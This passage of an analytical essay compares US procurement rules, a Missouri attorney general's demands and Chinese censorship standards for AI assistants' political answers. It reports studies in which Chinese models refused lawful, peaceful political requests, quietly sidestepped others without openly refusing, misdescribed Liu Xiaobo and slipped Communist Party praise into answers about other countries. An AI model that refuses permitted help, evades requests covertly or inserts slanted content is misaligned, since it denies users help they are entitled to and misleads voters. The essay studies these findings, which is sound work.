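| Final clause, in force since 19 October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity | Bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses |

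The government can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the model, up to 25 percent of the order's value.

Companies objected mostly on practical grounds. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft worried about who would be responsible when a contractor supplies somebody else's model. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft. A coalition of contractors said its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality" in systems they don't control.

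Critics of the neutrality rules were relieved by the final text. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, in Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. For instance, one official might treat the statement that voter impersonation is rare as fact, and another as ideology. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that such contestable criteria let the government use federal contracts to discipline developers. The final clause reduces that danger, but Trump's order still binds the agencies.

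### Missouri's complaint about a ranking

State officials have pressured the companies behind consumer assistants more directly. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last. *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, from Bailey's office, calls the answers deeply misleading, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, among other policies.

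Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, arguing that the companies may have deceived customers by advertising their products as neutral. He demanded all internal records on how the companies select or censor the material their AI uses, and an explanation of why the chatbots appeared to deliberately rank Trump low.

Bailey, a Republican official, was using a law against deception to challenge an unflattering opinion about a Republican president. No ranking of presidents on antisemitism is simply correct, so the answer was poor evidence of deception. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes his letters as a pressure campaign and notes the irony that he called the answers censorship while in effect complaining that the companies had not censored their models enough.

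A company has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand even if it never reaches court. It would be cheaper to make the assistant refuse to rank presidents, or to rank this one higher.

### China's approval system

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. The regulator can fine or shut down companies that break the rules.

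The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for these duties. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Developers must also filter their training data, and may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy".

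In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the analyst Bit Wise explains how testing worked under a 2024 draft of the standard. Developers ran the tests themselves and had to show that the model refused at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. They updated the questions every month as censorship instructions changed. The standard was formally voluntary, but the authorities also ran their own tests before granting a licence, and provincial regulators often demanded higher scores.

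Researchers have found that Chinese models answer questions about Chinese politics very differently from other models. Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

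The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so differences in technical quality can't fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but one model isn't enough to prove it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests about China and 24 percent of identical requests about a foreign country. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user with the same petition in China to official channels. The models refused even more than half of the requests to organize in support of the government.

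American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of requests about China and none about the foreign country. Chinese regulation therefore can't be the only reason models treat China differently.

Counting refusals can also miss some of the control. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23 percent of the political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English.

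### Chinese models abroad

These restrictions can affect voters in other countries. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports how often material about China largely displaced the country in question, on the ten most affected topics:

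| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi soon began praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. An AI model scored the answers, and each question was asked only once per language. The models ran through an intermediary called OpenRouter, so users of the companies' own apps may see different answers.

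An Australian voter would probably notice an answer like Kimi's and ignore it. A missing fact about a candidate would be harder to spot. However, there is little sign that China's rules favour particular parties abroad, and DeepSeek did not stand out from its Western rivals in the Swedish test.

A model's political answers can also depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from mostly Western models on questions about China, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Another company may therefore be able to remove some restrictions, though not necessarily those that developers have trained into a model.

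Chinese censorship may also influence Western models, because their training text includes material from China's controlled media. Fortune (2026) reports evidence of this effect but no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

### How the two systems differ

| | US federal contracts | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Conditions for selling to the government | Conditions for offering a service to the public |
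| Reach | Models that agencies buy, and perhaps consumer versions | Public assistants in China, and often the same models abroad |
| Standard | Accuracy and objectivity, with an undefined test for ideological content | Official values and lists of forbidden content |
| Appeal | Contractors can take disputes to independent courts, but the order itself gives them no enforceable rights | Companies can seek review, but the courts are under Communist Party leadership |

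An American developer can give up federal contracts and still offer the public an assistant that criticizes the president, while a Chinese developer has no comparable choice. GSA removed most of its neutrality language after companies and civil society groups criticized it in public, and voters can replace the administration that wrote the order. The American system could still influence political answers, but it differs in kind from Chinese censorship because independent courts, elections and open criticism limit what officials can do.

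These protections depend partly on voters being well informed. If officials could control what most assistants said about the government, they would influence the elections that are supposed to hold them to account.

### Keeping ministers at a distance

Some democracies let public bodies handle political information without letting ministers decide individual cases. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, which is under the interior ministry, publishes the Wahl-O-Mat voting guide. But an editorial team of young voters drafts the guide's statements with political scientists and other experts. The parties then supply their positions and reasons, and the team chooses the final 38 statements from a longer list.

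Parties can also challenge the result. Shortly before the 2019 European election, a court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop offering the Wahl-O-Mat because users could compare only eight parties at once, which disadvantaged small ones. The agency settled with Volt, the party that had complained, and the site returned before election day.

Broadcasting offers other models. British ministers appoint the chair of the regulator Ofcom, but Ofcom decides whether a programme was impartial and publishes its reasons. In 2025, the High Court overturned two Ofcom rulings against the channel GB News. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and officials may hold at most a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a public broadcaster.

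These arrangements would be harder to apply to AI assistants. The Wahl-O-Mat's editors can argue over 38 statements, but nobody can agree in advance on answers to millions of questions. Ofcom relies heavily on complaints about programmes that anyone can watch, while the user of an assistant sees only their own conversation.

Reviewers can check an assistant's answers by sampling them, even when there are millions. With a random sample of 2,000, they could estimate the share with a particular fault to within about two percentage points, whether the assistant had given one million answers or 100 million. If two people spent ten minutes each on every sampled answer, 20 reviewers could finish in under a week. But if only 1 percent of the questions concerned a particular judge's race, the sample would contain about 20 answers on it, far too few to detect a modest slant.

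The reviewers would also need either access to private conversations or realistic test questions. Every party on the ballot could contribute questions and check whether the assistant described that party's positions correctly. Such a panel could reliably find missing candidates and misstated policies. It would have much more trouble deciding whether an answer about a voter ID law was neutral, because its members would disagree about what neutrality requires.

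### Officials or companies

Some people would prefer that no public body judge neutrality. Whoever wins the next election inherits the power to define bias, even if those who wrote the rule would never have trusted them with it. A single official standard could also give every assistant the same slant, which competition could not correct. Developers might also have their assistants avoid any criticism of the government to be safe.

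Others think it is worse to leave the decision to companies. Nobody elected Elon Musk to decide how Grok describes political violence, and users who disliked the change had no right to appeal. Officials must at least act under published laws, and courts can overrule them. Even without a rule, officials can still press companies in private, where nobody can challenge the request.

Both arguments give good reasons to distrust the side they criticize. It therefore seems safest to give public bodies tasks that don't require them to define neutrality, such as checking that an assistant lists every candidate or that a developer's published system prompt is the one in use. Governments could also require developers to publish every request from an official to change a political answer, and to say whether they complied. In the opening example, voters would then learn before the election that Brandt's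 office had asked for the rent-cap figure to be removed.
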